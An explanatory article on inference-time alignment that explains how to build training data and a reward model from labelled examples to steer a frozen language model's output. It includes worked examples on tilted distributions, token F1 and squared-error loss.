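# Steering a frozen language model with a reward model trained on labelled task data

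## What the method does and what it needs

A language model is a program that continues text. People usually adapt one to a task, such as answering complaints or summarising articles, by training it further, which changes its weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it. Reward-guided decoding keeps the weights fixed. A second, usually smaller model learns from labelled examples to score how well a piece of text fulfils the task, and its scores steer the first model's output. Researchers class the technique as "inference-time alignment", where inference means running a model rather than training it.

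The reasons for steering a frozen model instead of training it further are mostly practical. Deng and Raffel (2023) point out in *Reward-Augmented Decoding* that further training can make a model worse at text unlike the new training data, that training done on one model does not carry over to another, and that it can be prohibitively expensive for very large models. Developers who rent a model over the internet may have no choice, because its owner may not give them access to the weights.

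### How a language model writes

A language model takes in and produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) uses GPT-2, an OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each step, the model takes the prompt and the prefix (the tokens it has produced so far) and computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Adding 1 to a single token's logit therefore multiplies its odds relative to each other token by e, about 2.7. Much of the steering in this field consists of such additions.

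A decoding rule then picks a token. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes the usual rules. Greedy search always takes the most probable token, which tends to produce repetitive text. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, often from only the k most probable tokens (top-k) or the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a threshold (top-p). A temperature setting controls how often less probable tokens are drawn. The chosen token joins the prefix and the model runs again, until it produces a special token that ends the response. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

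"Frozen" means that the model's weights stay the same throughout. The output can still vary because sampling is random, but the distribution over possible responses to a given prompt is fixed. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts the temperature, the stopping rule and the length limit as part of that distribution. This is sensible, because changing the temperature changes the distribution being steered.

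### What a reward model is

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number rating the response. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the typical design as an ordinary language model network with a small added part, called a "value head", that outputs one number instead of logits. Most reward models used for chatbots learn from comparisons in which a person has marked one of two responses as better. Those most relevant here learn from scores, so training them is a regression problem.

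A regression model predicts a quantity, while a classifier predicts a probability for each category. An output of 0.7 from a classifier can mean a 70 per cent chance that a reply is helpful, whereas 0.7 from a regression model can mean that the reply deserves a helpfulness score of 0.7 out of 1. A classifier should output nearly 1 for any reply that is certainly helpful, even if it is only slightly helpful, but a regression model can score that reply lower than a very helpful one. Regression training usually minimises squared error, so a prediction of 0.7 against a target of 0.9 gives a squared error of 0.04, and a miss twice as large gives four times that.

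### One small task from start to finish

Suppose a housing association wants a frozen model to draft replies to tenants' complaints. The association has 4,000 old replies, each with the complaint that prompted it and a supervisor's mark from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The builder turns these marks, which are the labels, into target scores, here by rescaling them to run from 0 to 1, so that a mark of 4 becomes 0.75. The builder then trains a small model to predict the score from the complaint and reply together, and checks its predictions on a few hundred replies kept out of the training.

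When a new complaint arrives, the frozen model proposes text and the reward model scores it. The system can have the frozen model write several complete replies and send the one with the highest score (best-of-K). Alternatively, it can score possible next tokens while the model writes the reply and use the scores to shift the logits. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) divides the field the same way, into sequence-level and token-level methods.

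Published systems have the same parts. Deng and Raffel trained GPT-2 Small on two million comments that people had rated for toxicity, and used it to steer much larger models. To steer sentiment, *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) used a reward model with only 66 million weights, trained on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes.

The idea predates today's chatbots. In *Learning to Decode for Future Success*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2017) trained a network to predict an unfinished translation or summary's final BLEU or ROUGE score (two standard measures of word overlap with a human-written reference), and used the prediction to help choose the next word. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) instead used a classifier to estimate whether the finished text would have some attribute, such as formality. Reward-augmented decoding, introduced in 2023, used a regression model trained on graded labels. The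 approach has since spread beyond tone and style. Wu lists uses in matching human preferences for helpful and harmless answers, in program code (where the score can be the share of tests passed) and in step-by-step reasoning. The survey by Wang, Xu and colleagues adds models that describe images.

### The same reward model, used for retraining

The housing association could also use its reward model to retrain the language model by reinforcement learning. The language model writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million such rounds in their main experiments. After training, the reward model is no longer needed, and the retrained model answers at its normal speed.

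With a frozen model, the reward model has to run for every reply, but the builder can adjust the strength of the steering or swap in a different reward model without retraining the language model. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, call retraining the language model "generator improvement" and steering a frozen one an "inference-time add-on". Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that both can approximate the same target distribution.

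### The objective and its solution

The obvious aim, to get the highest reward possible, is a bad one. Korbak and colleagues show that a system which maximises expected reward and nothing else ends up putting all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. This would happen even with a perfect reward model. An imperfect one makes matters worse, since its scores are least reliable on text unlike anything in its training data, and a hard search for high scores tends to find such text. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the frozen model. For a given prompt, choose the distribution q that maximises

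E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(q ‖ p)

where

- x is the prompt and y is a complete response;
- p(y|x) is the probability that the frozen model gives to y;
- q(y|x) is the probability that the steered system gives to y;
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score;
- E is the average over responses drawn from q;
- β is the steering strength, a positive number the builder chooses;
- KL(q ‖ p) is the KL divergence, the sum over all responses of q(y|x) · log(q(y|x) / p(y|x)).

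The KL divergence takes the logarithm of how many times more probable steering has made each response, and averages it over the steered system's responses. It is zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise, and it becomes very large when q gives high probability to responses that the frozen model would almost never produce.

This objective has an exact solution:

p*(y|x) = p(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

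The distribution is called tilted because it reweights each response in the frozen model's distribution by its score. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) uses the term "optimal tilted policy". Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version of the following proof. Taking the logarithm of the solution and rearranging it gives the reward in terms of p*, p and Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the terms in p and leaves (1/β) · (log Z(x) − KL(q ‖ p*)). Z does not depend on q, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when q = p*.

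Notation varies between papers. Ziegler et al. and Korbak et al. put β in front of the KL term, so a large β in their papers means weak steering, whereas here it means strong steering. Mudgal et al. write λ for the steering strength.

A numerical example shows what the tilt does. In it, β is 3 and the frozen model can write only three replies to a complaint about a leak.

| Reply | Frozen probability | Reward | Probability × exp(3 × reward) | Tilted probability |
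|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We have received your complaint." | 60% | 0.2 | 1.09 | 21.7% |
| "Sorry about the leak. A plumber will ring you." | 30% | 0.7 | 2.45 | 48.7% |
| "Sorry about the leak. A plumber will come at nine on Tuesday." | 10% | 0.9 | 1.49 | 29.6% |

Z is the sum of the fourth column, 5.03. Average reward rises from 0.42 to 0.65 at a KL divergence of 0.34, giving an objective of 0.54, compared with 0.42 for the unchanged frozen model. Always sending the third reply earns the highest reward, 0.9, but its KL divergence of 2.30 reduces the objective to 0.13. With β at 10, the tilted distribution would give that reply a probability of 71 per cent. Supervisors gave high marks to replies that named a time, but the reward model's training data doesn't record whether anybody had booked a plumber.

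### Why Z is out of reach

With three possible replies, Z is a sum of three terms, but for a real model it has a term for every response the model could write. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10^94 sequences of twenty tokens, and each would need both a probability and a score. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) gives this combinatorial growth as the reason exact computation is often infeasible. Z also has to be recomputed for each new prompt.

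Z equals the average of exp(β · r) over responses sampled from the frozen model, so in principle it can be estimated by sampling. When steering is strong, however, a few rare, high-scoring responses make up most of that average, and a sample of ordinary size misses them. Ziegler and colleagues sampled and reweighted responses in this way to estimate the best achievable reward for continuations of 24 tokens, but even at that length the method took too much computation at the larger KL divergences. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) also say in *Direct Preference Optimization* that estimating Z takes a lot of computation.

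Practical methods avoid computing Z. When a system compares two responses to the same prompt, Z cancels, so the ratio of their probabilities is their ratio under the frozen model times exp(β × the difference in reward). Rafailov and colleagues use this cancellation to retrain a model without a separate reward model, and Wang, Chen and colleagues use it to revise responses from a frozen model. Token-level methods normalise over the vocabulary at each step. This sum is easy to compute because it has one term per token (50,257 for GPT-2), but these methods need to score unfinished responses. They also solve a slightly different problem, since Mudgal and colleagues note that their token-by-token objective is more restrictive than the one for whole responses.

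A system can therefore fail in two ways, which Korbak and colleagues recommend keeping separate. The reward model may fail to capture the task, which makes the tilted distribution the wrong target, or the target may be right but the sampling method may fail to reach it. More sampling can help with the second problem but not the first, where it may make the output worse.

### What a builder must have

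The method first needs labelled data, and the amount varies widely with the task. Ziegler and colleagues needed only 5,000 human comparisons to train a reward model for a style of writing but used 60,000 for summaries, and Deng and Raffel's toxicity model was trained on two million rated comments.

The builder must also be able to sample from the frozen model, preferably many times per prompt. Best-of-K requires nothing else, but the method of Wang, Chen and colleagues also requires that the model can continue from a prefix the builder supplies.

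Token-level steering needs the logits, or at least the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, so it can't be used with a commercial service that returns only text. Yang and Klein add that their classifier has to divide text into the same tokens as the frozen model. This limits the reuse of a trained scorer with other models.

Lastly, the frozen model must already write good responses some of the time. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) describes this as a fundamental limitation of methods that rely on sampling. Under the formula for the tilted distribution, if rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 3, steering can multiply the odds of one response against another by at most exp(3), or about 20. A response that the frozen model would write once in a thousand attempts would then appear at most about once in fifty.

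## Turning labelled examples into scored responses

A reward model learns from examples that each consist of an input, a response and a target score. The housing association's archive nearly has this form because a supervisor marked every old reply. Most labelled data has gaps. For example, exam questions with reference answers include no wrong answers, and a collection of rated comments includes no prompts. How the builder fills the gaps depends on the kind of label.

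### Texts that people have already rated

Texts that already have numerical ratings for the attribute the builder wants to control take the least work to prepare. Deng and Raffel took their two million comments from the Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification dataset, which gives each comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1. The score is the share of raters who called the comment toxic, so 0.5 indicates disagreement among raters rather than mild toxicity. Each comment becomes one training example with its rating as the target score. Steering raises whatever the reward model predicts, so a builder who wants less toxicity has to reverse the scale somewhere, for instance by subtracting each score from 1.

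For sentiment, Deng and Raffel trained the reward model first on product reviews from Amazon Polarity and then on film reviews from SST-2. Both datasets label each review only as positive (1) or negative (0), so a model trained on them behaves like a classifier and may score a lukewarm recommendation as high as an ecstatic one.

One text can have several ratings. Each Jigsaw comment has seven, including toxicity, insult, threat and identity attack. In *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024) trained one model to predict all seven and steered with only the toxicity prediction. The same text can also appear more than once with conflicting scores. If a short comment appears three times with scores of 0, 0 and 0.6, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average, 0.2. Troshin and colleagues also trained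 a faster reward model on an existing reward model's predictions instead of the original ratings. Text steered with it was slightly more fluent at low toxicity. They conjecture that the existing model had averaged out the conflicting scores, giving the faster model one consistent target per text.

The ready-made ratings are for comments and reviews that people wrote, and the training examples contain no prompts. The reward model therefore learns what a toxic comment looks like, but not how to tell whether a reply answers a question. That is enough for toxicity or sentiment, but it wouldn't be enough for the housing association.

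### Questions with a reference answer

Many datasets pair each input with one good output, such as a question with its answer or an article with its summary. The reward model needs worse outputs too, so the builder samples several candidates per input from the frozen model and scores each against the reference with a metric, such as the word-overlap measures BLEU and ROUGE. For short answers the usual choice is token F1, where a token is simply a word. It combines precision, the share of the candidate's words that appear in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the candidate:

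F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the question "Which river flows through Vienna?", the reference is "the Danube", which becomes the single word "Danube" if the metric ignores articles.

| Candidate | Precision | Recall | Token F1 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Danube" | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| "the Danube River" | 1/2 | 1 | 0.67 | Yes |
| "Vienna lies on the Danube in eastern Austria" | 1/7 | 1 | 0.25 | Yes |
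| "not the Danube" | 1/2 | 1 | 0.67 | No |
| "the Rhine" | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The full sentence is correct but gets a low target, well below that of the flat denial. If a reward model learned these scores perfectly and the steering strength were 3, as in the earlier example, steering would multiply the odds of "Danube" relative to the full sentence by exp(3 × 0.75), or about 9.5. That might be useful in a quiz program, but it would make a chatbot that should reply in sentences worse.

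*Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) gives a similar example in which "Sweden" scores 1.00 and "The country is Sweden" scores 0.40 when articles are counted. On a set of questions about long conversations, the same model's average F1 ranged from 18.7 to 52.9 per cent when only the answer prompt changed, because some prompts produced shorter answers.

*Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared metrics with human judgments. Two of its authors marked 1,288 answers from eight models as correct or incorrect. Exact match, which is 1 only when the answer is identical to the reference, had a correlation of 0.22 with their marks. Token F1, converted to a yes or no at a threshold of 0.5, had a correlation of 0.40. A threshold of 0.3 raised this to 0.45, and one of 0.8 lowered it to 0.24. The sentence about Vienna would be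 marked incorrect at all three thresholds. A language model asked to judge whether each answer matched the reference had a correlation of 0.85.

A reward model learns from single answers, and *CUS-QA* (2025) found language model graders consistently better than other metrics at scoring these. The word-overlap metrics BLEU and ROUGE-L had correlations above 0.85 with human judgements on its text questions, but those figures compare the average scores of whole systems, where errors on single answers partly cancel. *VākQA* (2026), a set of spoken questions in Telugu, includes an example of such an error. The reference named a region affected by cyclones, a candidate listed the states in that region, and both exact match and F1 gave it 0.

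For free-form answers, a language model judge is usually the better source of target scores. It needs one extra model call per candidate, but only while the builder is making the data. *ListQA* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with human graders on 92.8 per cent of 3,313 list items. But *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checking, cites a language model that passed 33.6 per cent of the wrong answers to a set of competition maths problems, and others that approved a response consisting only of a colon. A builder can easily test for the second fault by giving the judge some empty and nonsensical responses.

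### Labels that mark the best candidate

Metric scores can also become binary labels. In *SummaReranker*, Ravaut, Joty and Chen (2022) used a summarisation model to generate 60 candidate summaries per article, 15 with each of four decoding methods. They scored the candidates against the reference summary, labelled the highest-scoring one 1 and the others 0, and trained a classifier to predict the probability that a candidate was the best. They trained on only the top and bottom candidates from each set of 60, which saved time and made the two classes easier to tell apart.

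They chose two classes because ROUGE scores can tie. Summaries that differ only in words absent from the reference get the same score, so the scores gave too little information to rank the candidates fully. For one model's summaries of Reddit posts, 15 candidates had on average only about four distinct scores on ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of adjacent words. All 15 tied in up to 24 per cent of the Reddit sets, compared with at most 0.5 per cent of the sets for CNN and Daily Mail news articles. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words instead of the words themselves, hardly ever produced ties.

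A "best" label doesn't record how much better the best candidate is than the others. Two candidates that score 0.41 and 0.40 are labelled 1 and 0, just as they would be if they scored 0.60 and 0.20. Best-of-K needs only the order, so it loses little. Methods that add the reward to logits also use the size of the gap, so the original metric score is more informative for them. With only a "best" label, the housing association also can't tell when all the drafts are bad and a person should write the reply.

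The labels came from word overlap, but people also saw some of the improvement. Three graduate students compared 50 pairs of summaries per dataset for faithfulness to the article. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, they preferred the classifier's choice 49 per cent of the time and the summarisation model's usual output 32 per cent, with ties making up the rest. On XSum, a set of one-sentence BBC summaries, there was no real difference, at 30 and 28 per cent.

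### Answers that a program can check

For a maths problem with a known answer, or a programming task with unit tests (short programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected result), the builder samples candidates, checks each one and records 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of two models and removed duplicates, which left about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 270,000 to MATH, a set of competition problems. A solution that reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning still gets a 1. Wang, Li and colleagues accept this error because earlier researchers had trained good reward models on such labels.

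A checker works only where somebody has supplied an answer or tests. New inputs come without them, so the reward model learns to predict the checker's result. *Aletheia* (2026) describes models of this kind that score code without running it. Earlier researchers found that rewriting a program without changing what it does can mislead these models.

Checkers make mistakes, and each mistake gives the reward model a wrong training target. Gupta and Joshi find that answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while unit tests mostly err by accepting wrong programs. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three rule-based answer checkers on general questions. At least 98 per cent of the answers they accepted were correct, but they accepted only 35 to 58 per cent of the correct answers. *TinyV* (2025) traces wrongful rejections mainly to differences of language, format and notation.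 For example, a strict checker might reject "Donau" when the labelled answer is "Danube". Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, accepted 15.3 per cent of the samples that a longer set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the longer tests had rejected the others by mistake.

Random mistakes do limited damage. Suppose a checker accepts wrong answers at rate a and rejects correct ones at rate b, whatever the answers look like. A candidate with probability q of being correct then gets an average label of

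a + (1 − a − b) · q

Gupta and Joshi use this relation to analyse reinforcement learning, and it also applies to a reward model's targets. With a at 0.05 and b at 0.30, candidates whose true chances of being correct are 0.9 and 0.1 get average labels of 0.635 and 0.115. Their order is unchanged, but the gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.52. The builder can offset this by making β about 1.5 times as large. Systematic mistakes are worse because no value of β corrects them. For example, if the checker rejects every number written in words, the reward model learns that numbers in words are wrong.

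### When there are only good answers

A helpdesk's archive may contain only the answers that staff sent. The builder can give these answers a high target score and treat the frozen model's own samples as worse, as a system called BBox-Adapter does.

Navarrete-Parra, Uc-Cetina and Reyes-Magaña (2023), in *Aligning a medium-size GPT model in English to a small closed domain*, worked with 90 Spanish questions and answers about a university degree. Their starting model was DialoGPT, a conversational model that they had fine-tuned on translated Reddit conversations and then lightly on the 90 pairs. They sampled five answers to each question, and a person rated each sample between 0 and 1, so the samples were not assumed to be bad. The 90 original answers were given a score of 1.0, which brought the total to 540 scored triples.

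Those 450 ratings were probably worth the effort. About 44 per cent of the finished system's answers either matched the originals or suited the question, so the sampled answers in the training data probably included good ones, and giving them all a low score automatically would have mislabelled those. The study also gives reason for caution about metrics, because plain sampling scored higher on BLEU (20.7 against 17.0) even though human judgement favoured the system with the reward model. Navarrete-Parra and colleagues attribute the low BLEU scores to short answers and to having too few references for questions with many acceptable answers.

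Automatically giving the frozen model's samples low scores causes a second problem. If people wrote every high-scoring example and the frozen model wrote every low-scoring one, the reward model can do well in training by using length, punctuation or common phrases to tell human text from model text. This doesn't help later, when the frozen model writes all the candidates. Rating even some of the samples by hand weakens the link between authorship and score.

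### How many candidates, and from where

The number of candidates per input varies widely. *SummaReranker* used 60, the Spanish study used five, and *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) used four for each of 2,000 GSM8K questions. The language model in this last study fills in a response over several steps instead of writing from left to right. A verifier trained on those 8,000 samples helped raise the success rate from 68.7 to 78.8 per cent.

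Sampling more candidates per input makes it more likely that they include both good and bad ones. If the frozen model answers a question correctly one time in ten, the chance that every sample fails is 59 per cent with five samples, 21 per cent with fifteen and 4 per cent with thirty. But extra candidates for the same input add less information than new inputs would. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight responses to the same prompt, though the difficulty of the prompt may explain part of it. By the standard formula for correlated samples, eight verdicts on one prompt give about as much information about the checker's error rate as 1.7 independent verdicts. A builder with plenty of inputs should therefore take a few candidates from each. For a builder with only 90 questions, more candidates may be the only practical source of more data.

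The natural sampling temperature is the one the finished system will use, because the reward model will score text sampled at that temperature. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* matches its sampling settings to those of its main experiments. But a low temperature may yield near-copies, and a very high one yields gibberish, which only trains the reward model to recognise gibberish.

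Some evidence favours training on varied candidates. Ravaut and colleagues used beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial texts at once, and a variant that forces groups of those texts to differ. A classifier trained only on ordinary beam search candidates made one model's XSum summaries worse, and training on a mixture of both kinds removed the problem. The exact decoding method may matter less. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, got average improvements of 3.3 to 3.7 per cent with candidates from three different decoding methods, although they used the candidates to retrain a language model. Neither group compared temperatures, so a builder still has to test a few.

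The candidates usually come from the frozen model itself. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025) trains a separate verifier for each model that writes code, and *R2E-Gym* (2025) includes samples from its own code-writing model among 5,700 training examples. A verifier can miss many more wrong answers when the model changes. Gupta and Joshi cite one that recognised 68 per cent of wrong answers at first, but only 17 per cent as the model writing them became stronger.

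Samples from smaller models can still be good enough to train a reward model for a larger one. Wang, Li and colleagues trained a reward model on whole solutions sampled from models with 7 and 13 billion weights, then used it to choose among 256 solutions from a 67-billion-weight model. On GSM8K, this reached 92.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 88.2 per cent for a majority vote. On MATH, it did no better than the vote. All these models had trained on similar maths problems, which probably made their solutions look alike.

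### Ties and inputs where every candidate fails

Ties don't matter when the target is the score itself, since tied candidates get the same target. If the target instead marks the best candidate, the builder needs a rule for ties. They can mark every tied winner as 1, drop the input or break the tie with a second metric. Ravaut and colleagues ranked candidates by the sum of several normalised metrics, which separates many candidates that tie on a single metric.

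If every candidate answer to an input fails, the input offers no contrast between good and bad answers. Gupta and Joshi note that some reinforcement learning methods discard such inputs because the language model can't learn from them. A reward model trained on scores still learns that answers to this sort of question tend to be wrong, which helps if the system should pass hard questions to a person. It doesn't help the reward model choose between two answers to the same question, and with too many such inputs the reward model can reduce its error by recognising hard questions and ignoring the answers. Keeping a limited share of these inputs is a reasonable compromise.

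Before discarding examples where every candidate fails, the builder should read a few, since a wrong reference makes correct candidates fail. Gupta and Joshi report wrong reference solutions for 11 per cent of HumanEval, a widely used set of programming tasks. If the reference is correct, the builder can sample more candidates or add the reference itself as a good example. Adding the reference avoids more sampling but brings back the authorship problem.

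Some builders also balance the classes. *R2E-Gym* keeps equal numbers of successes and failures, so the reward model cannot do well by always predicting the more common result. But balancing shifts the predicted probabilities. If 10 per cent of candidates succeed and the training data contains 50 per cent successes, the odds of success in the data are nine times too high, and a candidate with a true chance of 50 per cent gets a prediction of 90 per cent. The ranking of candidates stays the same, but any cut-off needs testing on data with the natural proportion of successes. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025), which trained a verifier for a frozen code model on roughly balanced labels, found that the obvious cut-off of 0.5 was not the best one.

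### Errors that metrics and raters pass on

A reward model trained on a metric's scores learns the metric's faults along with its merits. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and metrics are closely related, since both take in text and output a judgement of quality. Researchers nevertheless study them separately, and fewer than 10 per cent of citations cross between the fields. Metrics often generate the training data for reward models, but Gehrmann finds that people who build reward models pay little attention to which metric they use.

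The choice of metric can matter more than its size. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million weights, on pairs of translations that were hard to tell apart. From English into Chinese, it picked the translation that people preferred 86 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. From Chinese into English, it did so 59 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for GPT-4o. In judging whether a summary's content came from the article, a metric trained on human ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgements, compared with 0.50 for the best prompted language model. Specialised metrics are therefore worth testing on the builder's own language and task.

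Gehrmann also lists biases that researchers have found in automatic scorers, including biases toward long answers, confident wording and polished style. A metric can also be poorly calibrated, ranking candidates correctly but exaggerating or shrinking the differences between their scores. Steering multiplies those differences by β and exponentiates them, so the distortion also affects the odds.

Human ratings have errors too. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports an average kappa of 0.80 between people grading the accuracy of answers, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. The raters of the summaries in Gehrmann's test agreed 73 per cent of the time. Averaging several ratings per text reduces random disagreement but not any prejudice the raters share, which in toxicity data can distort what the steered model writes. Gehrmann notes that automatic scorers already outperform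 non-expert raters in many cases, so hiring more non-experts may not improve the targets.

A small audit catches much of this. *ListQA* had people grade answers to about 200 questions, and Ho and colleagues used 161. A builder who grades a similar number can compare each grade with the answer's target score, and should check long and short answers separately.

### Splitting the data by input

The builder needs to hold out some data from training to check the reward model's predictions. The split has to keep all candidates for one input on the same side. If three answers to the Vienna question are in the training set and two are in the test set, the reward model can memorise that answers to this question containing "Danube" score well, and its test result will then look better than its performance on new questions. Reworded versions of a question should stay together for the same reason, as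 should letters from one tenant about the same leak.

The Spanish study did not properly separate its training and validation data. Its validation set was the original 90 pairs, all of which were also in the training set with a score of 1.0. A good validation result therefore showed only that the reward model could recognise answers it had already seen. Navarrete-Parra and colleagues acknowledge that it was hard to assess whether wrong answers got low scores. Setting aside 18 of the 90 questions, with all six answers to each, would have left 432 triples for training and 108 for a rough test on unseen questions.

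Leakage can also come through the language model. A summarisation model writes differently for articles it was trained on than for new ones, so its candidate summaries of training articles are poor training data for the reward model. Ravaut and colleagues split the training articles in half, fine-tuned one copy of the model on each half and used each copy to write candidates for the other half. A builder using a ready-made frozen model usually can't do this and may not know what the model was trained on. Using private or recent inputs reduces the risk.

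Finally, the measure used to judge the finished system should differ from the one used to make the targets. Deng and Raffel point out that two rival methods in their sentiment experiments were trained with the same classifier that graded the results. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by scoring candidates with the language model's internal representations and reporting results in ROUGE. The average improvement was 3.2 per cent, almost the same as the 3.3 per cent they got when they used ROUGE for both scoring and evaluation.

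## Training the reward model on the scores

Once every response has a target score, the builder can train the reward model by ordinary supervised learning. The model predicts a score for each training example, a loss function measures how far the prediction is from the target, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The choice of loss affects how the scores steer the frozen model, because it determines what a score of 0.7 means and whether the size of the gap between two scores is meaningful.

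### From language model to scorer

Reward models usually start as pre-trained language models. These are Transformers, networks that turn each token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and revise it over a few dozen layers. Each token's state draws on the tokens before it, so the last token's state can carry information about the whole prompt and response. The builder replaces the layer that computes the logits with a value head, which turns this state into a single number:

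r(x, y) = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, takes h from the last token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that encoder models, which read text in both directions, use the state of a special token instead. Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-based Regression*, note that the targets need rescaling, for instance to between 0 and 1, to keep training stable.

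*CRISP* (2026) is a typical recent example. It adds a randomly initialized layer to versions of the open language model Qwen3 with 0.6 billion and 4 billion weights, then trains the whole network, including the new layer, for two passes over the data.

Training every weight takes a lot of memory, because the training algorithm stores extra numbers for each weight it adjusts. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses less memory by keeping the original weights fixed and training small matrices that add to them. Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared the two methods at Google. LoRA trained less than 0.1 per cent of the weights, used 43 to 74 per cent as much peak memory as full training and ran 1.15 to 1.9 times as fast. The resulting reward models were about equally accurate, with 79.7 against 78.7 per cent on summaries,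 for example, and 82.2 against 83.2 per cent on helpfulness. With the smallest language model they tried, LoRA was slightly less accurate.

### Why squared error predicts the average

Suppose three supervisors judge the same reply and their labels are 0, 0 and 1. If the model predicts p, the average squared error is

(p² + p² + (1 − p)²) / 3 = p² − (2/3)p + 1/3

The derivative, 2p − 2/3, is zero at p = 1/3, which is the average of the labels. The same holds for any set of labels s with average m:

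E[(p − s)²] = (p − m)² + Var(s)

The variance Var(s) measures how much the labels vary and doesn't depend on p, so the best prediction is always m, the conditional mean, which is the average label given the text. Minimising the absolute error instead would give the median, as Song and Bahri point out, and the median here is 0. The mean suits steering better because the steering objective is an average of rewards, so replacing a reply's varying labels with their mean leaves the objective unchanged.

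Few texts appear in the data three times, so in practice the reward model averages over texts that it can't tell apart. Suppose several replies promise a visit in similar words, and supervisors gave high marks when the visit took place and low marks when it didn't. The best prediction for such a reply is the average of those marks.

Random marking errors therefore tend to cancel out, given enough examples. They still add to the measured error, so even a perfect model has an average squared error of Var(s), or 2/9 in the example. Disagreements between supervisors are harder to deal with, because a reply that everyone found slightly helpful can get the same score as one that only one supervisor in three found excellent.

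One option is to remove disputed examples. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five people compare most pairs of responses on a scale from −3 to 3. They dropped the 10 per cent of pairs on which even the three closest judgements spanned more than two points, and another 22 per cent on which the judgements averaged about zero. Agreement, measured by kappa, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Removing disputed pairs inevitably raises agreement to some extent, and it leaves few training examples of the hard cases that the reward model will have to score in use.

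### Smooth L1, cross-entropy and classification

Smooth L1 loss equals half the squared error when the error is below a threshold, usually 1, and grows linearly above it. An outlying label therefore affects the prediction less than it would under squared error. For marks of 1, 1 and 5, squared error gives a prediction of 2.33 and Smooth L1 gives 1.5. The lower prediction is an improvement if the 5 was a mistake, but not if one supervisor noticed something the others missed. When targets and predictions both lie between 0 and 1, no error exceeds the usual threshold, so the two losses lead to the same prediction.

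Binary cross-entropy is the standard loss for yes-or-no labels, and it also accepts targets in between:

loss = −s · log p − (1 − s) · log(1 − p)

Like average squared error, average cross-entropy is lowest when p equals the mean label, so labels of 0, 0 and 1 again give 1/3. But cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If the label is 1 and the model predicts 0.01, the squared error is 0.98 and the cross-entropy is 4.6.

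A model trained this way computes an unbounded number z (the log-odds) and converts it to a probability p. The builder must choose which to steer with. Two replies with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.99 differ by 0.01 in p but by 0.70 in z. At a steering strength of 3, steering with p would multiply the odds of the better reply by 1.03, while steering with z would multiply them by about 8.

Regression by classification divides the possible outcomes into classes and trains the reward model to predict a probability for each. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses three classes for solutions to maths problems: wrong, correct and unfinished. Unfinished solutions are those that ran past the length limit. A correct solution earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, so the probability of "correct" is the expected reward. If the reward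 model gives 0.5 to wrong, 0.3 to correct and 0.2 to unfinished, the score is 0.3.

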